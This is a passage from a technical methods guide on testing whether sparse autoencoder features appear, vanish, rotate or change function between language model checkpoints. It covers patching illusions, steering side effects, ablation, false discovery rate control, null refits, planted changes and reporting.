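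Their toy network copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units with the values $(x,0,x)$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but always stays at zero. Patching from an input $x'$ along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ gives

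$$\Big(\frac{x+x'}2,\ \frac{x'-x}2,\ x\Big)$$

and the output becomes $x'$, exactly as if the patch had replaced the third unit, which normally carries the signal. The disconnected unit supplies the variation, and the dormant unit turns it into an effect. In steering, the researcher supplies the variation, so a dormant direction is enough by itself. Adding 1 to the second unit raises the output by 2, although the network never uses that unit.

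Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of their names. The model should continue with the other name. They searched the hidden activations of one feed-forward layer for the direction that, when patched, most reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Patching it reduced this preference by 46.7% in log-odds, although patching the layer's entire activation vector didn't reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. In a similar test of a direction in the residual stream, the running sum that later layers read, the reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Both reductions were large enough to reverse the average preference.

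Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that such directions reflect how the network represents information and are not illusions. They also object that the test rejects the toy network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues treat as faithful. When they remove the part of that unit's direction that the output ignores, only 20% of the effect remains.

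That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If the remaining part is rescaled to length 1, it recovers the whole effect. But the remaining part of the illusory direction does too, because the toy network's single output responds to only one direction. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating this network's hidden units can make the illusory direction the faithful one.

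Wu and colleagues also point out that the feed-forward patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. That interpretation seems too strict. The model initially favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average, so cutting the log-odds by 46.7% reduces the preference to roughly 6 to 1. The patch therefore has a substantial effect, even though the model usually still favours the correct name.

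For claims about training, the label matters less than whether the model uses the direction on ordinary text. A dictionary is less likely than a direct search to produce a dormant direction, because it learns directions along which the activations vary. But choosing the few features with the largest steering effects out of thousands is partly a direct search, so it can still favour dormant directions.

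As with the dormant unit, a direction found at B may promote the right words at A even though A never produces that direction itself. The base models of Shi and colleagues are the closest published case, and no study seems to have steered an early pretraining checkpoint with a feature that formed later. This effect may not involve the later layers at all. In a transformer, a vector added at one layer also reaches the output directly, so a direction that resembles a word's output vector promotes that word. To measure this direct effect, the researcher can add the same vector after the last layer. If the effect is just as large, the early model has probably learned the word's output vector rather than a use for the feature.

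### Side effects

Steering can also disturb parts of the computation that the feature isn't meant to affect. Duan measured these side effects for 300 features in each of four models. The stability of a feature is the average absolute cosine between its effect on the outputs in one context and its mean effect over all contexts. Its collateral spread is the number of features at a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the outputs.

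Duan then tried to predict both from statistics available before steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to others in the dictionary and how strong its direct effect on the output is. The table uses new text to compare features Duan predicted to be clean with those predicted to be messy. An asterisk marks a difference that was significant before correction for multiple tests.

| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral spread, clean and messy |
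|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610, 0.538* | 3.49, 4.01* |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879, 0.803* | 0.68, 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174, 0.214 | 0.433, 0.450* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220, 0.212 | 0.209, 0.281* |

The predictions are somewhat informative, but the best predictor and the kind of side effect it improved differed between models, so a rule fitted at checkpoint A may fail at B. It is safer to choose control features at each checkpoint that resemble the tested feature on these statistics. A difference in side effects is then less likely to come from a poor choice of controls.

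Side effects also need calibration, because comparing them at one strength could mislead in the same way as comparing intended effects at one strength. Duan's main experiments used a strength of 1.0 in every model, which may be a much larger push in one than in another. In GPT-2, the predicted-clean features had less collateral spread at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, but the advantage weakened at 2.0. The threshold of 0.05 is also absolute, so if the later features double in scale between checkpoints, more of them will cross it even if the relative disturbance is the same.

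### Reading ablation and steering together

Ablation gives one point on the response curve, because removing a feature of strength 4 is the same as steering with −4 on that token. If the curve is roughly straight, adding 4 should have about the opposite effect, so a mismatch suggests that the curve bends between −4 and 4.

| Ablation | Steering | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | The model uses the feature | Whether the two change the same words in opposite directions |
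| Effect | No effect | The feature's effect is already at its maximum, or it works only alongside others | Steer on similar tokens where the feature is weak |
| No effect | Effect | The later layers can respond, but the model doesn't depend on the feature in this text | Whether the feature fires there, and whether a backup replaces it |
| No effect | No effect | The feature has no role in this text, the match is wrong, or the test is too weak | Repeat with a feature known to matter |

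The result for the GPT-2 feed-forward direction resembles the third row, because patching the direction alone had an effect but patching the whole layer didn't weaken the preference for the correct name.

A move from the third row at A to the first at B suggests that the earlier layers learned to produce a feature that the later layers could already use. The feature should then also fire more often or more strongly at B. A move from the first row to the third suggests that the model stopped producing the feature or gained a backup. Removing the feature together with its likely backups can tell these apart. If the feature moves from the fourth row to the first, the later layers have probably also become responsive to it, provided the steering test at A used a comparable strength and could have detected an effect.

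## Combining the checks into a verdict on one feature or many

The checks take very different amounts of time. At Li's speeds, comparing what 10,000 pairs of matched features add at one layer would take less than two minutes, and comparing the effects of removing them would take about three hours. Training one large dictionary can take longer than both, and a null based on refits needs several dictionaries. A researcher should therefore start with the checks that need no new dictionary and use the others only for features that remain unsettled.

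### The order of the checks

1. Test the code on altered copies of one dictionary. In one copy, Li renumbered the features and rescaled their weights in a way that left every contribution unchanged, and all 640 tested pairs passed the output test. In another, Li kept the directions but exchanged the encoder weights between features, and none of the 640 pairs passed. If either result comes out differently, stop and fix the code.
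2. Confirm that both checkpoints processed the same tokens, align their activation spaces if necessary, and measure how well each dictionary fits. If a dictionary fits one checkpoint badly, stop before claiming that a feature is missing there.
3. Apply A's dictionary, unchanged, to B. If a feature fires on the same tokens and its removal has the same effect, it has neither vanished nor changed its job. Stop, unless the claim is about a small rotation.
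4. Compare the feature's best match with the chance level. If the match is no better than chance, drop any claim about rotation. The feature may still have vanished.
5. Refit the dictionary on A, and on B if possible, by the same method as in the real comparison. If the change is no larger than the refits produce, stop and report that the test detected no change.
6. Train fresh pairs of dictionaries and measure the change again in each. If it doesn't recur, stop.
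7. Ablate and steer at both checkpoints, with matched controls. A claim about these two checkpoints can stop here.
8. Repeat the model's own training run with new seeds. Only claims about what a training method does in general need this.

For a single feature chosen in advance, ablation and steering should come straight after step 3, because they take seconds and may settle the question. Latent scaling and the same-model controls replace the matching in step 4 when using a crosscoder.

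Stopping early usually leaves a claim undecided rather than refuted, which is how Chen and colleagues treat their GRPO result.

### Which results support which claim

| Claim | Checks it needs | Results that support it | Results that defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeared | Several dictionaries at each checkpoint; B's dictionary applied to A | Nearly every dictionary of B has the feature, none of A's does, and removing it from A does no more than a control | B's feature already fires on the same tokens in A, with the same effect |
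| Vanished | Several dictionaries at each checkpoint; A's dictionary applied to B | Nearly every dictionary of A has the feature, none of B's does, and removing it from B does no more than a control | A's feature still works in B, or several of B's features together do the same thing |
| Rotated | Alignment, refits at both checkpoints, correlation of strengths | The feature fires on the same tokens, turns further than in the refits, and has a similar new direction in every dictionary of B | The new direction differs between seeds, or alignment removes the turn |
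| Kept its job | Ablation and steering at both checkpoints, with a margin for "the same" | The effects agree within the margin | The effects differ by more than the margin in several dictionaries, and the controls don't explain it |
| Changed its job | Ablation and steering at both checkpoints, with controls and likely backups | The effects differ by more than the margin in several dictionaries, and the controls stay the same | The controls change by the same factor, or A's feature still has its old effect in B |

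The margin is essential for the claim that a feature kept its function, because a weak test can miss a real difference. Li's bound of 0.25 on the output error is an example of a margin chosen before the main measurements.

Many features will show a mixture of changes:

| Direction | Tokens | Effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | Same | The feature rotated and kept its job, so the later layers now respond to the new direction |
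| Same | Same | Changed | The feature changed its job because the later layers treat it differently |
| Same | More than before | Same on each token | The model uses an old feature in new places |
| Divided among several features | Same for the group | Same for the group | The feature split, in the model or only in the dictionary, and did not vanish |
| Changed in every dictionary | Same or different | Too small to measure | The representation changed, with unknown consequences |

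The use of old features in new places fits the title of the paper by Galichin and colleagues, which describes fine-tuning as repurposing representations. The last pattern is the easiest to overstate. Huang ranks causal claims in five levels, from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution and a mechanistic role. Claims about a feature that changed in every dictionary, but that no one has successfully ablated or steered, belong at one of the two lowest levels. Chen and colleagues stopped using the word "rewiring" for their result when their causal test failed to confirm it.

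### False discovery rates

With thousands of features, some will pass any test by chance. At $p<0.01$, about 100 of 10,000 unchanged features will appear to have changed. That is tolerable if the researcher flags 2,000 features, but if they flag only 150, most of those may be false.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false changes among those reported. The usual way to limit it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Zhang, Zou and Tse (2019), in *Adaptive Monte Carlo Multiple Testing via Multi-Armed Bandits*, set out as follows. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest rank $r$ for which

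$$p_{(r)}\le\frac{r}{m}\,\alpha$$

and report the first $r$ features. With $m=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.05$, a single feature needs a p-value of 0.000005 to pass alone. But 1,000 null draws can't give a p-value below 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The procedure then reports either at least 200 features or none, because the threshold doesn't rise to that minimum until rank 200, where it is $200/10{,}000\times0.05=0.001$.

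| Null draws per feature | Smallest p | Fewest features the procedure can report |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.05 | 10,000 |
| 199 | 0.005 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 200 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 20 |
| 199,999 | 0.000005 | 1 |

With twelve refits, the smallest possible p-value is 0.077, so the procedure could never report a change, however large. Omitting the added 1 from the p-value is worse, because unchanged features can then get p-values of exactly zero, which pass any correction. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculate that 30,000 unchanged genes with 1,000 permutations each would give about 30 such p-values. With the same number of permutations, 10,000 unchanged features would give about 10.

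Zhang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 10 to 100 times as many null draws as tests, which here means 100,000 to a million per feature. That is feasible for random directions but not for refits. Some methods use fewer draws on features whose result is already clear. Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024), in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values*, draw permutations one at a time and can stop at any point without invalidating the test. *A constructive approach to selective risk control* (2024) instead adds permutations in rounds, only for the hypotheses still under consideration. Both could shorten ablation tests, where each control needs a separate run of the model. They would save few refits, because each refit gives one draw for every feature at once.

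The procedure's basic guarantee also assumes that the p-values for the unchanged features are independent. This is doubtful because features of one dictionary share the random variation in its training. A stricter version holds under any dependence but divides $\alpha$ by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$, which is about 9.8 for 10,000 features.

### Pooled nulls

A researcher can get much smaller p-values from the same refits by pooling the null values from all features into one distribution. For example, twelve refits of 10,000 features give 120,000 null values. *A Comparison of Two Classes of Methods for Estimating False Discovery Rates*, a paper on gene activity, describes pooling as popular in practice.

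Pooling assumes that the statistic has the same distribution for every unchanged feature. Suppose instead that one feature in ten fires rarely, and that refitting turns these rare features by more than 30 degrees 5% of the time but turns the others that far only 0.1% of the time. The pooled rate is

$$0.1\times5\%+0.9\times0.1\%=0.59\%$$

With a pooled null, a rare feature that turns by 30 degrees gets a p-value of about 0.006, although its true p-value is 0.05. About 59 of 10,000 unchanged features would turn at least this far, as the pooled null predicts, but 50 of them would be rare. The researcher should therefore pool only features with similar firing rates and recurrence, or divide each feature's change by its own typical change in the refits.

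Features that did change can also contaminate the pool. *A comprehensive evaluation of SAM, the SAM R-package and a simple modification* explains that shuffling the two conditions mixes the values of truly changed genes, which makes the null distribution too wide. *Detecting differentially expressed genes for syndromes by considering change in mean* addresses this by pooling only genes that had a p-value of at least 0.1 in a first test. Shuffling checkpoints causes the same problem, but refitting a frozen model does not, because none of the model's features changed.

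With few refits, it may be simpler to count positives. *Genome-wide localization of mobile elements* estimates the false discovery rate as the average number of positives in permuted data divided by the number in the real data. If 600 features cross a threshold between checkpoints and an average of 45 cross it in null refits, the estimate is 7.5%. This is somewhat too high if many features really changed, because fewer unchanged ones are left to cross by accident. If the average of 45 comes from four refits with 20, 30, 35 and 95 positives, the estimate could be anywhere from 3% to 16%. *Computationally efficient permutation-based confidence interval estimation for tail-area FDR* gives a confidence interval for this kind of estimate.

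Another method avoids p-values altogether. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested which of 512 SAE features in a small Pythia model help to predict whether a film review is positive. For each feature, Enkhbayar generated a "knockoff", an artificial feature with the same correlations but no link to the answers, and let a classifier use both. The score $W$ is the weight of the real feature minus that of its knockoff. For an irrelevant feature it is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of very negative scores estimates the number of false positives among the very positive ones. The threshold $t$ is the smallest value for which

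$$\frac{1+\#\{W\le-t\}}{\#\{W\ge t\}}\le q$$

With $q=0.1$, the method selected 129 features. Its guarantee on false positives may not hold here because the knockoffs follow a normal distribution, whereas SAE features are never negative and most are zero on most tokens. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, but limiting false positives doesn't establish that the unselected features are irrelevant.

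The idea suits checkpoints fairly well because a null refit can act as the knockoff. $W$ would be a feature's turn in the real refit minus its turn in the null refit. If 400 features had a $W$ of at least 10 degrees and 15 had a $W$ of −10 or less, the estimated false discovery rate would be $(15 + 1)/400$, or 4%. Dependence is again the weak point, because if one refit happened to be noisier overall, most of the signs would shift together. The researcher should therefore repeat the calculation with several pairs of refits.

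### Selection and the unit of replication

When a researcher picks features for their large measured drift, part of that drift is due to chance. Suppose refit noise accounts for 80% of the variation in measured drift and real differences for 20%, both with normal distributions. Of 10,000 features, the 100 with the largest drift would average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. If the researcher measured the same 100 again with fresh dictionaries, they would average only 0.5 standard deviations above it.

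The test needs both fresh tokens and fresh dictionaries. Decoder directions don't depend on the evaluation text, so an accidental rotation is still there when the researcher runs new text through the same dictionaries. To get both, the researcher can, for example, choose features with two pairs of dictionaries on half of the documents, then test them with six other pairs on the other half.

Thousands of features or millions of tokens do not make up for a small number of dictionaries. Suppose a match rate varies with standard deviation $\sigma_D$ between dictionary pairs, and individual features vary around it with standard deviation $\sigma_F$. The variance of the average over $n$ pairs with $m$ features each is

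$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_F^2}{nm}$$

With $\sigma_D=2$ percentage points, $\sigma_F=50$, two pairs and 10,000 features, the standard error is 1.4 points from the first source and 0.35 points from the second. Using ten times as many features reduces the second to 0.11 points but doesn't change the first.

Li states that the published intervals come from resampling the features while keeping the SAEs fixed. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the interval for the pass rate was 9.6% to 14.2%. The rate ranged from 11% to 15% across the five SAEs, so no single seed dominated the result. The interval alone could not have shown this, because it only reflects variation between features.

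The right unit of observation depends on the claim. Generalising to other text requires resampling documents. For a claim about two particular checkpoints, each pair of dictionaries counts as one observation. A claim about what reinforcement learning does to models requires repeated training runs. By Chen and colleagues' bound, reaching $p=0.05$ takes at least 19 runs of one method, and each run must be further from the base than any two runs are from each other.

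### Planting a change of known size

A negative result means little unless the procedure could have found a change. To test whether it could, the researcher can add known changes to the activation vectors and run every step on them, including the filters and the correction for multiple tests. Turning a feature's direction by a known angle, as described for null steps, simulates a rotation. Subtracting a feature's contribution simulates its disappearance, and adding a new direction on chosen tokens simulates a new feature. Simulating a change in how later layers use a feature requires editing those layers, because editing activations at the dictionary's layer doesn't change how later layers respond to a given input.

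Suppose the researcher turns 200 features by 10 degrees, 200 by 20 and 200 by 40, and the procedure detects 12, 90 and 170 of them. Its power $\pi$ is then 6%, 45% and 85%. If $N$ features in the real comparison had changed, the procedure would miss all of them with probability

$$(1-\pi)^N$$

provided the misses are independent. Requiring this to be at least 5% gives the largest number of changes that a completely negative result allows: one turn of 40 degrees, five of 20, or 48 of 10. The researcher can then rule out more than a handful of turns of 20 degrees or more, but cannot say that nothing changed.

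Planted runs need a baseline of ordinary refits with new seeds, because an otherwise identical run from the same seed is not a fair comparison. In *How Small Can We Go?* (2026), changing one batch of training data by one part in ten million at the start left only 64.7% agreement between the resulting dictionary and the original. More than a third of the features would therefore differ even if the planted change did nothing. The same change at step 4,000 left 99.9% agreement, which suggests that warm-started refits are less sensitive, although this result comes from a single seed.

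The planted changes can also be too easy to detect. If the researcher takes the features' strengths and directions from the dictionary under test, each change fits that dictionary perfectly, so the measured power is too high. Taking them from a dictionary trained with another seed is more realistic. Planting the changes in B's activation vectors also tests whether the procedure can detect them amid the real differences between A and B.

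If a test misses a known change, its failure to find another change should not count as evidence that there was none. When Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison on text from the training task, it did not detect even the change from SFT, which their main test had detected clearly. They therefore drew no conclusion from its result for reinforcement learning.

### An invented example with 10,000 features

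This example uses invented numbers. A researcher has a dictionary of 10,000 features for checkpoint A and wants to know which changed by checkpoint B. The code tests pass, both checkpoints process the same text, and the dictionaries fit equally well.

| Step | Features left | Verdict on those that drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | |
| Fires on at least 100 tokens | 9,600 | 400 too rare to test |
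| A's dictionary gives a different result on B | 2,700 | 6,900 kept their job |
| All four other dictionaries of A have the feature | 1,500 | 1,200 undecided, because dictionaries often miss them |
| Change exceeds the pooled refit null at $p<0.01$ | 820 | 680 with no detected change |
| Change recurs in six fresh pairs of dictionaries | 590 | 230 undecided |
| Ablation or steering gives a clear result on fresh tokens | 470 | 120 changed, with unknown consequences |

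Of the final 470 features, 330 rotated but kept the same function, 60 rotated and changed function, and 80 vanished. If the researcher had matched a single dictionary from each checkpoint and found partners for 55% of the features, 4,500 would have seemed to vanish.

The null comes from twelve refits, pooled among features with similar firing rates. It predicts about 15 false changes among 1,500 features, or 2% of the 820 that pass, yet 230 of those 820 failed to recur. Some may have been real changes too small to show up in every pair. But a gap this large would also suggest that refitting is noisier at B than at A, where the researcher measured the null, so the null would be worth repeating at B. Many of the 680 features with no detected change may also have turned by 10 degrees, if the procedure has only 6% power to detect turns of that size.

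### The cost in dictionary trainings

The table gives the number of dictionaries to train from scratch for two checkpoints and one layer:

| Purpose | Minimal version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| First dictionary at each checkpoint | 2 | 2 |
| Refits for the nulls, half at each checkpoint | 2 | 38 |
| Six fresh pairs to confirm the changes | 0 | 12 |
| One Gaussian surrogate and one untrained model | 0 | 2 |
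| Another dictionary width, two seeds per checkpoint | 0 | 4 |
| Planted changes of three sizes, two seeds each | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 4 | 64 |

The minimal version gives a corrected match rate and a rough baseline for ablation, but it can't show that a named feature vanished or rotated. The full version has 19 null refits at each checkpoint, which allow a p-value as low as 0.05 for one feature chosen in advance. For thousands of features, the researcher still has to pool or count results.

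Warm starts can need far less data than training from scratch. In *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) adapted a dictionary for the language model Mistral-7B to its chat version with 5 million activation vectors. The adapted dictionary's sparsity and reconstruction were competitive with those of one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. At that ratio, the full version's 56 refits, fresh pairs and planted runs would together use about a third as much data as one ordinary dictionary. However, good reconstruction doesn't mean that the features have settled, and a brief refit may understate real rotations.

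Benchmark scores don't show whether a dictionary trained on less data is good enough. In one comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, a dictionary trained on 5 million vectors scored 0.708 on a test of predicting a concept from a single feature, while one trained on 500 million scored 0.684.

Controls can take more compute than the comparison. The data released with *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* include 112 dictionaries for the fine-tuning chains and 144 for null steps and null chains. Causal tests usually take less. Huang's main run on GPT-2 took 199 seconds on a laptop processor. But running 99 controls for each of 590 features at Li's speed of 1.1 seconds per test would take about 18 hours at one checkpoint, which is why causal tests come last.

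### What to disclose

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends publishing reconstruction, matching scores with their null, agreement on held-out activations, and checks against known features or downstream effects together. A comparison of checkpoints should also state:

- the checkpoints, layer and text, and whether both checkpoints processed the same tokens;
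- the type, width, sparsity and training budget of the dictionaries, and which of them shared starting weights or seeds;
- the fit and the share of dead features at each checkpoint;
- the matching rule, the cut-off, the number of candidates and the chance level;
- the number of dictionaries and training runs, and which of these the intervals resample;
- the number of features tested, excluded and undecided, with the null counts after the same filters;
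- the number of null draws behind each p-value, and which features share a pooled null;
- the ablation and steering effects at both checkpoints, with the full spread of the controls;
- the size of planted change that the procedure can detect, and how often it does so;
- which hypotheses and cut-offs the researcher fixed in advance (Li marks every later analysis with a dagger);
- the hardware and software versions, since Chen and colleagues' results shifted with the type of GPU.

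Rounding could also look like a significant difference, so Chen and colleagues score a statistic only if its standard deviation between runs is larger than the last digit they report. Publishing the code that produces each number helps too. The *Null-step control* release includes a script that writes the manuscript's figures directly from the recorded tables, so a reader can rerun it and compare the output.
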